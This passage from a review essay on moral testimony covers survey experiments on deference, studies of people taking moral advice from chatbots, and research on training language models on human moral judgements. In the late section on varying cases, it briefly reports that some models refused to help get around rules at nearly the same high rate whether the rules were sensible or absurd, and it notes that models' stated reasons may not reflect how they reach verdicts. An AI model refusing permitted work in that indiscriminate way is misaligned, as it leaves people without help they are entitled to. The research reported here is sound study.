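- The feelings could have come first. Participants answered the question about feelings before the one about authenticity and couldn't go back. Someone who had just said that she disliked Eleanor may have been reluctant to say anything nice about her on the next screen.
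- A third judgement could have affected both answers. If "rather than thinking further" made Eleanor seem lazy, participants might have liked her less and *also* doubted that she was being true to herself.

The same goes for Andow's analyses. People who expect others to lie often about morality may be suspicious in general, and that general suspicion, rather than their beliefs about lying, could lower their ratings of testimony.

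The cooking stories are also a problem for the authenticity explanation. Deferring about the pan lowered Eleanor's authenticity rating by 0.75 points. If authenticity affected feelings about as much as it appeared to in the moral stories, people should have liked her about a quarter of a point less, but they liked her equally on average whether or not she deferred. Brick suggests that only moral deference makes Eleanor inauthentic, rather than just less authentic, because it was the only case where her average authenticity rating fell below the midpoint. This may be right, but it would mean that authenticity affects feelings only when it is low enough, which the analysis didn't test.

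Participants may not even have been judging authenticity. The more they agreed that eating meat is wrong, the more they thought the vegetarian Eleanor was being true to herself. Perhaps some took "true to herself" to mean something like "doing the right thing". A more direct test would vary authenticity in the story. In one version, for instance, Eleanor could be someone who has cared about animals since childhood and takes her friend's word because it fits that concern.

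### How far these results generalise

Other researchers don't appear to have published replications of these studies. Brick's second study reproduced the main result of the first, but with the same story. As Brick points out, the story is one of the best-known examples in the literature, so we may learn something about what drives the debate from people's reactions to it, even if they react differently to other cases.

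Li's experiment comes closest to a cross-cultural test. The gap between moral and factual testimony was about twice as large among American adults as among Chinese adults. This fits Mogensen's view, which draws on sayings common in Western popular culture, such as "be true to yourself." But Li asked who had the better reason, not who was being authentic, and other differences between the two countries may explain the result.

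Small changes in wording can also greatly change people's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy of Art and Aesthetics* describes studies in which people considered two speakers who disagreed about whether something was beautiful. When Cova and colleagues asked who was *correct*, most people said neither. When Cova asked who had said something *true*, the most common answer, given by 40% of participants, was that only one speaker had. A question about whether you "know" that an action is immoral may be just as sensitive to wording. Some participants may have taken it to ask whether you would be certain, or whether you would know why it is immoral.

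### What each side can use

Andow's results are awkward for Hills, whose complaint is that Eleanor lacks understanding, not knowledge. If ordinary people had the same objection, they should have said that a friend's word can give you moral knowledge, and on average they didn't. Andow says the results also challenge philosophers who think the problem with deferring is purely moral, not epistemic. Hills could reply that people don't carefully distinguish knowing from understanding. Andow accepts this is possible, but he didn't ask about understanding, so his survey can't show whether they do.

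Sliwa, who blames some of the unease on controversy, can point to the role of perceived disagreement. But controversy seems to explain at most part of the reaction, and Brick doubts that it drives the asymmetry. People can reasonably disagree about the best way to cook meat, yet nobody seemed to mind Eleanor taking her friend's word for it. (Brick didn't ask how much disagreement participants thought there was about searing pans, and it is probably less than there is about vegetarianism.)

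If authenticity does explain the reaction, Mogensen, who doubts the ideal, would count that in favour of optimism. Brick replies that this depends on what people mean by authenticity, and considers three possibilities:

- **Living by your own moral outlook.** Some psychologists think that people see a person's moral sensibility as the core of who she is. If so, taking moral beliefs from someone else could seem like a failure to be yourself. Whether this helps pessimists depends on whether it is a good account of identity and whether we have reason to live by it.
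- **Standing out from the herd.** It is hard to see why we should want people to have different moral beliefs from each other, so this ideal would help optimists. But Brick doubts that participants had it in mind. People disagree a lot about morality, so taking one person's word on a moral question is more likely to set you apart from others than taking her word about cooking. Deferring about meat should then have made Eleanor seem more authentic, and it did the opposite.
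- **Not being a poser.** People may suspect that Eleanor wants to impress her friend, or will pass off her friend's opinion as her own. Posing is easy to condemn, but a person can defer without doing it.

The third possibility gives pessimists little support, since it is close to Sliwa's suggestion that people object to ulterior motives. It is also fairly easy to test with a version of the case in which Eleanor tells everyone at dinner that she has given up meat because her friend says it is wrong, and that she can't explain why it is. She would still be deferring, but without posing.

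## Experiments in which people receive moral advice

Brick's participants judged how someone else responded to a friend's word. Other researchers have put people in Eleanor's position by giving them a moral problem and some advice, then measuring how much their answers change. In most recent experiments, the advice comes from a *large language model*, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This lets researchers get an argument for either side in seconds, keep the wording fixed, and change only the name of the supposed author.

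In these experiments, "advice" has a looser meaning than it does in Hills's work. Sometimes it is a recommendation without reasons, which is close to pure moral testimony. Comparing recommendations with and without reasons is an obvious way to test whether people follow the source or the reasons.

### Whether it matters who gives the advice

In an early experiment, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (*The moral authority of ChatGPT*, 2023) found that ChatGPT's moral advice was highly inconsistent but still influenced people's judgements, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Participants also underestimated its influence. According to a Scimex press release about the study (*Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*), 80% of them said the advice hadn't affected their answers.

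Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, ran three studies using more everyday problems. In the first, 189 people in the UK read six dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would sell for $300 online. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants were told that the author was Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. Each participant saw only altruistic advice (keep your promise to your uncle) or only egoistic advice (take the $300). They answered with a slider, which the researchers scored from −50 for the egoistic option to 50 for the altruistic one.

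People who read altruistic advice gave more altruistic answers than people who read egoistic advice, by about 13 points under one label and 15 under the other. The study had no group without advice, so it can't show which kind of advice changed people's answers. It also can't show that the two labels were equally persuasive. Based on the published figures, the true difference in their persuasiveness could plausibly be as large as 9 points in one direction or 13 in the other, and 13 points is close to the effect of the advice itself.

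Other experiments support the same conclusion, however. Wolff's dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026), reports four more studies and found no meaningful difference between the influence of human and AI advisers. In one study, participants saw advice from both at once. When the two conflicted, people's choices depended on what each adviser recommended and how helpful it seemed, not on which was the AI.

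People do say they care who gives them moral advice. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, studied attitudes to *artificial moral advisers*, which are AI systems designed to help people make ethical decisions. In four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants in total, people were more averse to moral advice from AI than from humans. They especially distrusted advisers of either kind who gave *utilitarian* advice, such as to kill one person to save several, and they expected AI to give such advice. Even when participants agreed with an AI adviser's decision, they expected to disagree with that adviser in future more often than with a human one.

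In the laptop study, too, participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than GPT-4o (58 against 51 out of 100), though they rated the advice as equally good whether it was attributed to the philosopher or to GPT-4o. Landes and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, in which people rated a language model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than a moral expert's. Readers may simply like fluent prose, so these ratings don't establish that the model is a better moral judge. But together the results suggest that people can distrust an adviser and still be impressed, or at least influenced, by its advice.

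### An adviser with a bad record

People learn very little about an adviser from a label, so in their second study Landes and colleagues gave 490 participants some experience with one. Each person first answered either the laptop dilemma or a similar one about a used car, along with some others. They then tried "AdviceAI", which was described as an experimental system that needed testing but was really GPT-4o with hidden instructions. They asked it two questions about problems someone might face, and then saw its advice on one of the other dilemmas.

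Some participants used a useful version of AdviceAI, and others used a useless one. When one person asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version suggested trying interpretive dance and buying potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useful version's advice at 38 on average and the useless version's at −33. Finally, all participants returned to the laptop or car scenario and saw altruistic or egoistic advice from the first study, presented as AdviceAI's.

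The average changes, calculated from the published statistical model, were:

| AdviceAI so far | After altruistic advice | After egoistic advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 6.2 points more altruistic | 17.6 points more egoistic |
| Hopeless | 11.5 points more altruistic | 17.6 points more egoistic |

The adviser's poor record made no detectable difference. The adviser with the poor record was slightly more persuasive, but this could easily be chance. This study was larger than the first, so its null result is stronger evidence. The poor record is unlikely to have narrowed the 24-point gap between the two kinds of advice by more than about 5 points.

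Landes and colleagues also report that answers moved by 18.5 points on average. This figure counts movement in either direction, so it includes people who moved away from the advice and people who just placed the slider slightly differently the second time. The researchers also chose these two dilemmas because the advice had worked on them in the first study, so the figure probably overstates the effect of moral advice in general.

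An adviser's track record should matter much more to someone who is taking the adviser's word than to someone who is judging the argument for herself, because even a person who usually talks nonsense can remind you that you made a promise. The second study therefore seems to show that people respond to reasons, although participants may also have changed their minds about AdviceAI when it said something sensible. Their average rating of the hopeless version had risen from −33 to about 1 by the end.

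### Whether it matters what reasons come with the advice

Krügel and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether moral advice is more persuasive when it includes reasons. They gave 1,269 people the *footbridge dilemma*, in which you can save five people from a runaway trolley only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Participants saw advice with or without a short argument, and were told that it came from either ChatGPT or a human moral adviser. They accepted the advice no more readily when it came with an argument, whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or the human.

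The published version, *Justification optional* (2026), suggests that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. Someone who can't bear to push the man or to let the five die may be glad of any recommendation because it lets her stop thinking about the problem, and an argument wouldn't add much to that relief.

The third study by Landes and colleagues had 663 participants, all of whom tried out the useful version of AdviceAI. They then saw egoistic advice about the laptop or the car in one of three forms:

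- **Good reasons:** the same argument as in the earlier studies.
- **No reasons:** a recommendation to take the higher price, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, so that it was as long as the others.
- **Bad reasons:** for example, that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

Answers became 6.9 points more egoistic on average after the bare recommendation and about 10 points more egoistic after the good reasons. (The 10-point figure is an estimate based on the paper's combined average of 8.4, and it assumes that the two groups were about the same size.) The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Landes and colleagues conclude that the reasons were no more persuasive than the recommendation alone.

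That conclusion is a little too strong. A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that the true effect of advice with good reasons could be anywhere from 1 point smaller to 7 points larger than that of advice without reasons. At the top of that range, adding reasons would double the effect of the advice. So the study makes it unlikely that the reasons accounted for nearly all of the persuasion, but they could have accounted for half of it.

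People who saw the bad reasons moved 6.9 points in the *opposite* direction, towards keeping the promise. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this and advise caution about it. One reason for caution is that nobody answered the dilemma twice without seeing advice in between. If people tend to become more altruistic when they think about a promise a second time, the bad reasons may have had no effect of their own. Either way, the recommendation didn't persuade people when it came with absurd reasons.

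### Whether this is deference

According to Landes and colleagues, participants deferred to advice after checking it for obvious problems. If it seemed good enough, they moved towards its recommendation. People often treat computer code from a chatbot this way, glancing over it for mistakes and then trying it without working out whether it will run.

This is close to what non-reductionists think hearers may do with testimony in general, which is to trust it unless they notice a defeater. Participants noticed that the absurd reasons were a defeater. A history of recommending interpretive dance is surely a defeater too, but it made no detectable difference in the second study.

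Whether the participants deferred depends partly on how deference is defined. Landes and colleagues use a broad definition from *Authority or Autonomy?* (Worsnip, Lane and Napolitano 2025), a review of philosophical and psychological work on deference to experts. On this definition, people defer when they give someone's word considerable weight as evidence, even if they also rely on their own reasons. Eleanor is a more extreme case, because she adopts a belief on her friend's word alone.

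Most participants in the third study probably didn't do what Eleanor does. In the groups that saw good reasons or no reasons, the average answer moved from 25.3 to 16.9, which is still on the altruistic side of the scale, so on average people still favoured keeping the promise, but less strongly. Fritz would say that becoming less confident when someone disagrees with you is not moral deference. Some participants may still have deferred, though, because an 8-point change in the average could mean that everybody moved a little, or that one person in twelve went from one end of the slider to the other.

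The bare recommendation may also have worked by prompting people to find a reason themselves. Suppose you think you should let your uncle have the laptop, and AdviceAI tells you to sell it online. You wonder why, and the answer is easy to find because the restated dilemma mentions the extra money. If you then decide that $100 is a lot to give up for a casual promise, you have changed your mind for a reason you found yourself. The recommendation only prompted you to look for it, like the professor's hint to the logic student.

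This explanation fits much of the evidence. If it is right, spelling out the reasons would add little, because people had already thought of the main one. An adviser's bad record wouldn't matter much either, since a bad adviser's suggestion can still prompt people to think. The explanation fits less well with the result about the squirrels, because participants who read about them could still have thought of the money. Perhaps they assumed that the squirrels were the best reason anyone could give for selling online, and so didn't look for others.

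The "good" reasons may also not have been very good. In the first study, participants rated the quality of the egoistic advice at 39 out of 100 and the altruistic advice at 79. Part of the case for breaking the promise was that the uncle would probably see it as a smart financial move. Someone who considered that claim carefully could reasonably dismiss it, and her answer would then look as if she had read only the recommendation. A fairer test would use an argument that people find strong when they read it on its own.

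Wolff's results also suggest that people do more than check for signs of trouble. In a study of nine life-and-death dilemmas, advice based on moral rules made people more likely to choose the option that respected those rules, but utilitarian advice had little effect. If people went along with any recommendation that seemed good enough, both kinds should have worked. (Perhaps some people think that advice to kill someone is itself a sign of trouble.)

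### How to tell deference from a response to reasons

Asking people what persuaded them won't settle the matter. Participants in the third study mostly said that AdviceAI hadn't affected their answers, and they tended to deny that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change those answers. Those who saw the good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, but their answers hadn't shifted detectably more than those of people who saw no reasons.

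Fileva's observation about speakers who change their minds suggests a better test. After participants give their second answer, the experimenter would tell them that AdviceAI chose its recommendation at random and ask them to answer again. Participants who changed their answer because they relied on the recommendation should then change it back, while those who found a reason of their own, or accepted one from the advice, would still have that reason for their new answer. This would take little extra work, since researchers who deceive participants normally have to tell them the truth at the end anyway. But some people may keep an answer only to seem consistent, so it would help to have a comparison group who learn nothing new before answering a third time.

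Researchers could also ask some participants to consider possible reasons for selling the laptop online, without recommending it. If these participants changed their judgments as much as those who got a recommendation, that would be good evidence that the recommendation works mainly by making people think.

Finally, participants could judge a new case, such as a promise to sell a bicycle to a sister. This would test one of Hills's six abilities, drawing a similar conclusion from similar reasons. Participants who have come to think that casual promises don't count for much should judge both the laptop and bicycle cases more leniently, but those who only took AdviceAI's word about the laptop have nothing to apply to the bicycle.

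### What a few minutes online can show

The participants were only imagining the laptop and the uncle, and they were being paid to finish a survey. Their "good enough" standard may therefore reflect how people treat surveys rather than how they treat moral advice. If the decision had been real, they might have thought much harder about the reasons. They might also have been more tempted by the $100 and more grateful to anyone who told them to take it.

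Landes and colleagues acknowledge that their participants all lived in the UK, that the dilemmas covered only everyday conflicts between self-interest and altruism, and that the effects may not have lasted. The advice was also fixed in advance. A chatbot that answers people's objections might persuade them more, and would give them more opportunity to examine its reasons. Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments with much more capable ones. The footbridge experiment, for example, took place in May 2023 and used text that ChatGPT had produced in December 2022.

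For the debate about moral testimony, the most important limit of these experiments is that no participant had a reason to trust the adviser as Eleanor trusts her friend. Participants knew only Frederick Shields's name and degree, and they had only a few minutes' experience with AdviceAI. The experiments show that a stranger's recommendation can shift people's answers somewhat, even when it comes without reasons, but they show much less about how people respond to advice from someone they have known for years.

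### Machines that give advice and machines that ask questions

A chatbot's design may affect how much people defer to it, even if they defer only a little. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, argue that artificial moral advisers should inspire their users to think, and shouldn't act as authorities. Hills draws a similar distinction between propagation and transmission.

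An *authority machine* tells you to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak. An *inspiration machine* might ask why someone would choose the pizza, or identify and explain the ethical principle your reasoning follows. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai want moral advisers to improve people's motives, and they think obeying a machine leaves those motives unchanged. If the machine stops working, its users are no better at morality than before, and may be worse if they are out of practice.

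They compare several designs that other philosophers have proposed:

- An *exhaustive* adviser makes the moral decisions itself, and people follow its guidance.
- An *auxiliary* adviser starts from values that the user has entered or chosen, works out what they imply, and warns her about biases. It doesn't encourage her to question the values.
- A *Socratic* adviser, which Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020, asks the user what her reasons are, what she means by a word, and whether two of her claims contradict each other.

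Landes, Voinea and Uszkai prefer the Socratic design. They also see promise in iSAGE, a proposed language model that would analyze a person's past decisions and help her see what she values.

One advantage they claim for inspiration is that the source doesn't have to be reliable, or even sincere. In the same way, the logic student would have understood her proof even if the professor had been joking.

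But this works because the student can tell a good proof from a bad one. A user who judges moral reasons poorly may think for herself and still go wrong, like the five-year-olds who accepted Li's reason about the toy. A machine also needs to be reliable in choosing which questions to ask. A Socratic adviser that always brought up the suffering of farm animals and never the livelihoods of farmers, or the reverse, could lead people to a conclusion without stating it. Unlike people who defer, they might not realize that the conclusion came from the adviser.

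Landes, Voinea and Uszkai recognise that whether something is an inspiration machine depends on more than its output. A user may hear the question "Are you sure you want the steak?" as an instruction. She has to take the machine seriously enough to think about its question, but not so seriously that she only tries to give the answer that seems expected. This will be difficult if Landes and his co-authors are right about the laptop experiments, because people moved towards a recommendation whether or not it came with reasons. Inspiration machines may also have trouble attracting users, who mostly expect an assistant to save them effort.

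Someone who has to decide by tomorrow, like the member of parliament, may need a verdict as well as questions. A machine could offer both by asking users for their own answer first, as Gary could do for himself. To find out which design leaves people better at moral judgement, researchers could assign different versions to different users for a few months, then test everyone on new problems without the machines.

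## AI systems trained on human moral judgements

The chatbots that gave people moral advice in these experiments had learned to do so from people. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, which includes many moral opinions. Developers then train it to give answers people approve of. One common method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, relies on people's verdicts, usually without their reasons.

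### From verdicts to a reward

Suppose a user asks about the laptop he promised to his uncle, and the model writes two answers. Answer A says that he should keep his promise unless his uncle releases him from it, and answer B says that he should sell the laptop online for more money. Training then goes like this:

1. People read both answers and choose the better one. They do the same for thousands of other pairs.
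2. Developers fit a second model, the *reward model*, which gives each answer a score, *r*. They adjust it so that its scores predict people's choices as well as possible. The predicted probability that someone prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is *r*(A) − *r*(B). This is the *logistic function* of the gap between the scores.
3. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

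If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, and the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and no gap gives 50%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%.

The scores don't show why the other 27% preferred B. They may have been careless, or they may think a casual promise to a relative doesn't count for much. Since step 3 trains the model towards higher reward rather than a 73/27 split, the model may end up recommending A nearly every time. *Governing AI through character* (2026), a study of public texts by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term *moral compression* for turning varied moral outlooks and disagreements into a portable principle, label or score. It adds that the company's own judgements often enter earlier, through its choice of principles, prompts and labels. So a model trained on ordinary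 people's verdicts also depends on someone else's decisions about what to ask them.

### Whether training is like being told

Lazar (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, asks whether learning moral reasoning through reinforcement learning gives a model the "right" kind of moral knowledge, and leaves the question open. One could approach it by comparing training with testimony, though this comparison is not Lazar's.

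Training a model on people's preferences between answers is more like practice with correction than like testimony. Someone learning to ride a bicycle improves similarly, by falling off when she leans too far. A person who prefers answer A to answer B isn't telling the model anything, and training doesn't require the model to assess whether she is trustworthy. One remark from a friend she trusts is enough to change what Eleanor believes about meat, whereas a single choice between answers has almost no effect on the model. Thousands of choices gradually change how it answers, even on questions that nobody rated.

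A written principle is closer to testimony. Suppose a company's instructions to a model include the sentence "Don't reveal one family member's secrets to another." A capable model can follow this without practice. If the company deletes the sentence, the model will probably go back to what it did before. Fileva's rough test is whether a belief would survive the speaker's change of mind. By that test, the model depends on the instruction much as Eleanor depends on her friend.

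The same test gives a misleading result for a model trained on ratings. If all the raters changed their minds tomorrow, the model would go on answering as before, but that wouldn't show that it had grasped any reasons. A habit would survive just as well. (Developers can also train a model on thousands of documents that state and explain a principle, which combines being told with a great deal of repetition.)

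### What Delphi learned

Liwei Jiang and colleagues introduced Delphi in 2021 and described it in a journal article in 2025. It is a well-known early attempt to teach a model morality from verdicts. They trained it on a large set of crowdsourced judgements about mostly uncontroversial cases. Given a short description of an act, it produced a verdict such as "wrong" or "okay".

Delphi often captured common moral intuitions, but small changes in wording could make it err. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* quotes some examples from Jiang and colleagues' own paper. Delphi classed torturing a cat in secret as "cruel", but classed doing so "if others don't see it" as "okay". It classed genocide as wrong, but as okay "if it creates jobs".

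A common objection is that Delphi learned only what people *say* is wrong. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares Delphi with a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. Such a system would reproduce common mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes a number smaller, and predicting people's answers wouldn't make it good at mathematics.

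The objection is fair, but Delphi hadn't reliably learned even what people say, since hardly anyone says that genocide is okay if it creates jobs. It had presumably learned that "creates jobs" usually appears in descriptions of acceptable things.

Learning what people say is wrong can also be a reasonable way to learn what is wrong. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives a qualified defence of crowd judgements based on the Condorcet jury theorem. If people are each more likely to be right than wrong, and err independently, the majority is more likely to be right than a typical member. For example, if five people are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. This helps only with questions that people tend to get right. If most of them share a prejudice on a question, a larger crowd would make the model more likely to be wrong.

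### Tests that go beyond the verdict

Delphi's mistakes were easy to see because its verdicts were absurd. A model with sensible verdicts might still have no idea why they are right, and most tests would not reveal this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. This is how many papers examined each of the following:

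| What the paper examined | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| The model's verdicts | 68 |
| Whether verdicts match a reference answer | 52 |
| Justifications for the verdicts | 33 |
| Consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| The quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Whether the model can tell which facts matter | 23 |
| Whether the model knows when it needs more information | 3 |
| Whether the justification is what really produced the verdict | 0 |

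Snoswell and colleagues also object that nearly all the papers used short cases in which someone had already picked out the relevant facts. They describe this as doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. They consider picking out what matters from a stream of ordinary information crucial for turning knowledge-that into know-how. Eleanor has a similar problem at Ruth's house, where nobody will tell her that Ruth has just changed the subject.

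Kilov and colleagues tried to measure this ability. In their first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 published moral vignettes. They had to identify the relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and note what else they would need to know. Then 590 other people compared the responses in pairs. The second experiment used 12 new vignettes with the important facts buried among irrelevant ones. It also added responses from professional philosophers and had 586 judges.

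Kilov and colleagues analysed the comparisons with a formula of the same form as the one in reward modelling, so we can convert their scores into percentages. On identifying the relevant features in the published vignettes, GPT-4o scored 0.33 above the human responses, which means a judge would prefer its response about 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14 above them, or about 53%. On the new vignettes, Claude scored 0.35 below the human responses, or about 41%. Two other models also did significantly worse than people on the new vignettes, but GPT-4o and the remaining two models did not.

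The change is suggestive, but the experiments differed in several ways. Besides being noisier, the new vignettes couldn't have appeared in the models' training data, and the experiments used different writers and judges. The researchers also used the best of several human responses to each vignette, but each model's first response. Because the judges were members of the public, the experiments measured which response *looked* better to them. This may be one reason the philosophers did no better than anyone else.

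### Deriving a rule and applying one

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) tested a model's ability to find a rule separately from its ability to apply one. In one case, a doctor has a terminally ill patient who wants help to die. The model first has to work out what an abstract value, such as the sanctity of life, requires in this situation, and then judge whether a particular action fits that requirement.

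They tested 18 openly available models, excluding those designed to reason at length before answering. A separate program, trained on human ratings, graded each model's reasoning. For the model with the best overall score, a version of Qwen 2.5, the program accepted 70% of the reasoning about what a value requires and 97% of the reasoning about whether an action complies. Seventeen of the 18 models did better on the second task.

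This is roughly what one would expect of a pupil who has learned to follow rules but not where they come from. However, on both tasks, the marking program agreed with human raters on only 75% of the examples used to check it. A score of 97% therefore means that the program rarely marked anything wrong, and a person might have done so more often. In another test, the models marked reasoning that someone else had supplied, and none gave the right mark more than 42% of the time on the first task. But that task had five possible marks and the second had only two, so guessing would also have produced a gap between them.

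### A more optimistic reading

Lazar, who worked on both *Beyond Verdicts* and *Discerning What Matters*, now thinks that models are much closer to some kinds of moral competence than many people believe. He describes a newer test in which his group asked models to identify the morally relevant facts in 1,000 cases, then added irrelevant details or surrounded the case with an unrelated conversation. The models mostly picked out the same facts. Lazar acknowledges that the test may be too easy, although the distractions did confuse a very small model. The test also compares a model's answers only with its own earlier answers, so it measures consistency and can't show whether the model picked out the right facts.

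Lazar also questions the pessimistic results from MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral cases for which philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria. The best models' analyses scored about 60% to 70%. Nobody had asked people to write analyses under the same conditions, so it is hard to say whether 70% is poor. When Lazar and Menghang Zhu had models write the criteria, as the philosophers had, the models scored up to 89% by the same method. He concludes that reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable".

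If he is right, a sceptic can no longer say that models give correct verdicts but poor explanations, though she can still doubt that a good explanation shows understanding. A student who has read every sample answer can write an excellent essay on promises and still treat her promises to her flatmates as Karl treats the father in the pub.

### Changing one detail at a time

A better way to find out what someone understands is to change the details of the case. In February 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, says in an article by his university's news service (UAB Reporter, 2026) that the paper's main distinction is between moral *performance* and moral *competence*. A model has moral performance if its outputs are morally appropriate,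 and moral competence if they are appropriate because they are based on morally relevant considerations. Kant's second shopkeeper, who gives correct change because it is good for business, has only moral performance.

The roadmap proposes testing models on unfamiliar cases and varying the details. A model should judge lying to your spouse more acceptable if the lie is part of planning a surprise party, but its judgement shouldn't depend on whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. The wording and format should vary too, because researchers have found models that gave opposite answers to the same question in open-ended and multiple-choice form. May doubts that current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might have it.

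Lazar reports two studies that vary cases in something like this way. He, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali asked models to help people get around rules, some sensible and some unjust or absurd. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whatever the rule. xAI's Grok helped with most requests, including harmful ones. Claude and Google's Gemini were better at distinguishing the sensible rules from the others, though every model sometimes defended rules that didn't deserve it. Lazar attributes these failures to how developers train the models, not to a lack of ability. If a model can explain what rules are for but enforces them even when they serve no purpose, it isn't using that explanation to decide what to do.

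The other study, with Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury, measured how coherent models' choices were. If saving ten people is better than saving five, a model should choose saving ten over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses saving five over that alternative. The researchers built 100 scales like this, with seven steps each. A model trained only to predict text scored 10%, and the best models scored between 70% and 80%. They did better on subjects close to those their developers had trained them on, as one would expect if some of their apparent values were habits limited to those subjects.

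### Training on reasons

If verdicts alone leave gaps like these, developers could try giving models the reasons as well. Anthropic has published an experiment with a method called Model Spec Midtraining. A *model spec* is a document that sets out how a developer wants a model to behave. Before training a model on examples of that behaviour, the researchers train it on many artificial documents that discuss and explain the spec.

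Researchers trained two models on the same examples, which showed preferences for certain cheeses. One model had first learned from documents that explained these preferences by the value of affordable products, and the other from documents that explained them by pro-American values. After the cheese training, each model generalised in line with the value in its documents. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, models trained in this way also follow their intended values significantly better in situations that never came up in training.

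The cheese experiment shows why a verdict isn't enough. Suppose two people both believe that eating beef is wrong, one because of what happens to the cattle and the other because of the effect on the climate. Both will avoid beef, but they may disagree about eggs, or about beans flown in from another continent. A third person couldn't work out from any number of verdicts about beef which of them to follow on these other foods.

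It also shows that a reason can guide behaviour without being a good one. Each model adopted whichever explanation the researchers had written, and the same method would presumably work with a bad moral reason. On Hills's account, you understand why something is wrong only if you have the right reason.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) reports that training on examples of good behaviour was often insufficient. The company got its best results by teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others, or by training it on richer descriptions of its character. Training Claude to advise users with ethical problems also improved its own behaviour in tests that looked very different from those conversations. Anthropic's overall impression is that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best. Aristotle's account of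 moral education similarly combines habituation with an understanding of reasons.

Anthropic had suggested this earlier, when it discussed Claude's *constitution*, the document that describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. The 2026 version gives reasons for many of its instructions. Anthropic therefore has a stake in the result, and it was testing its own models. It is also hard to separate the effects of reasons and information, because a text that explains a principle contains much more information about which behaviour the developer wants. Hills might see this extra information as a rival explanation, but Sliwa would not, since she thinks understanding why something is wrong is just knowing enough about why.

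*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) instead trains a model to work with whatever principles it receives. Each training task comes with a randomly chosen set of principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against each principle, and revises it. The researchers then test the model on principles it has never seen. The model learns a general skill, but only that of following someone else's principles well. In that respect, it resembles the auxiliary advisers that philosophers have proposed.

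### Whether the stated reasons do any work

Even a good explanation may have nothing to do with how a model reached its verdict. The seven-year-olds Rottman studied often seemed to make up their reasons after accepting a verdict. A model trained on millions of moral arguments can produce an explanation for almost any verdict, and none of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed had checked whether the models' explanations reflected how they reached their verdicts.

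*Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model by rewarding it when the principles it says it follows agree with how it responds to requests. For comparison, the researchers also trained models with separate rewards for the stated principles and the behaviour. Joint training made the stated principles match the behaviour better, including for kinds of request left out of the training.

Such a match makes a model easier to predict, which is useful to anyone who relies on it, but it doesn't show that the principle produced the behaviour. Eleanor could accurately report that she avoids meat because eating it is wrong, and always choose meals without it, without knowing anything more about why eating it is wrong. The match also doesn't show that the principle is good, since a model could accurately describe a bad principle and follow it faithfully.

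Sceptics sometimes make the stronger claim that a machine could not have moral understanding however well it reasoned. Hills's account gives them little support, because she mostly requires abilities that researchers can test for. She also requires true beliefs, though, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Callahan's account supports the sceptics more. If moral understanding includes responding to reasons with one's feelings, a model could explain exactly why Daniel should have driven Mrs Ortiz to the hospital, judge every similar case correctly, and still lack part of that understanding.
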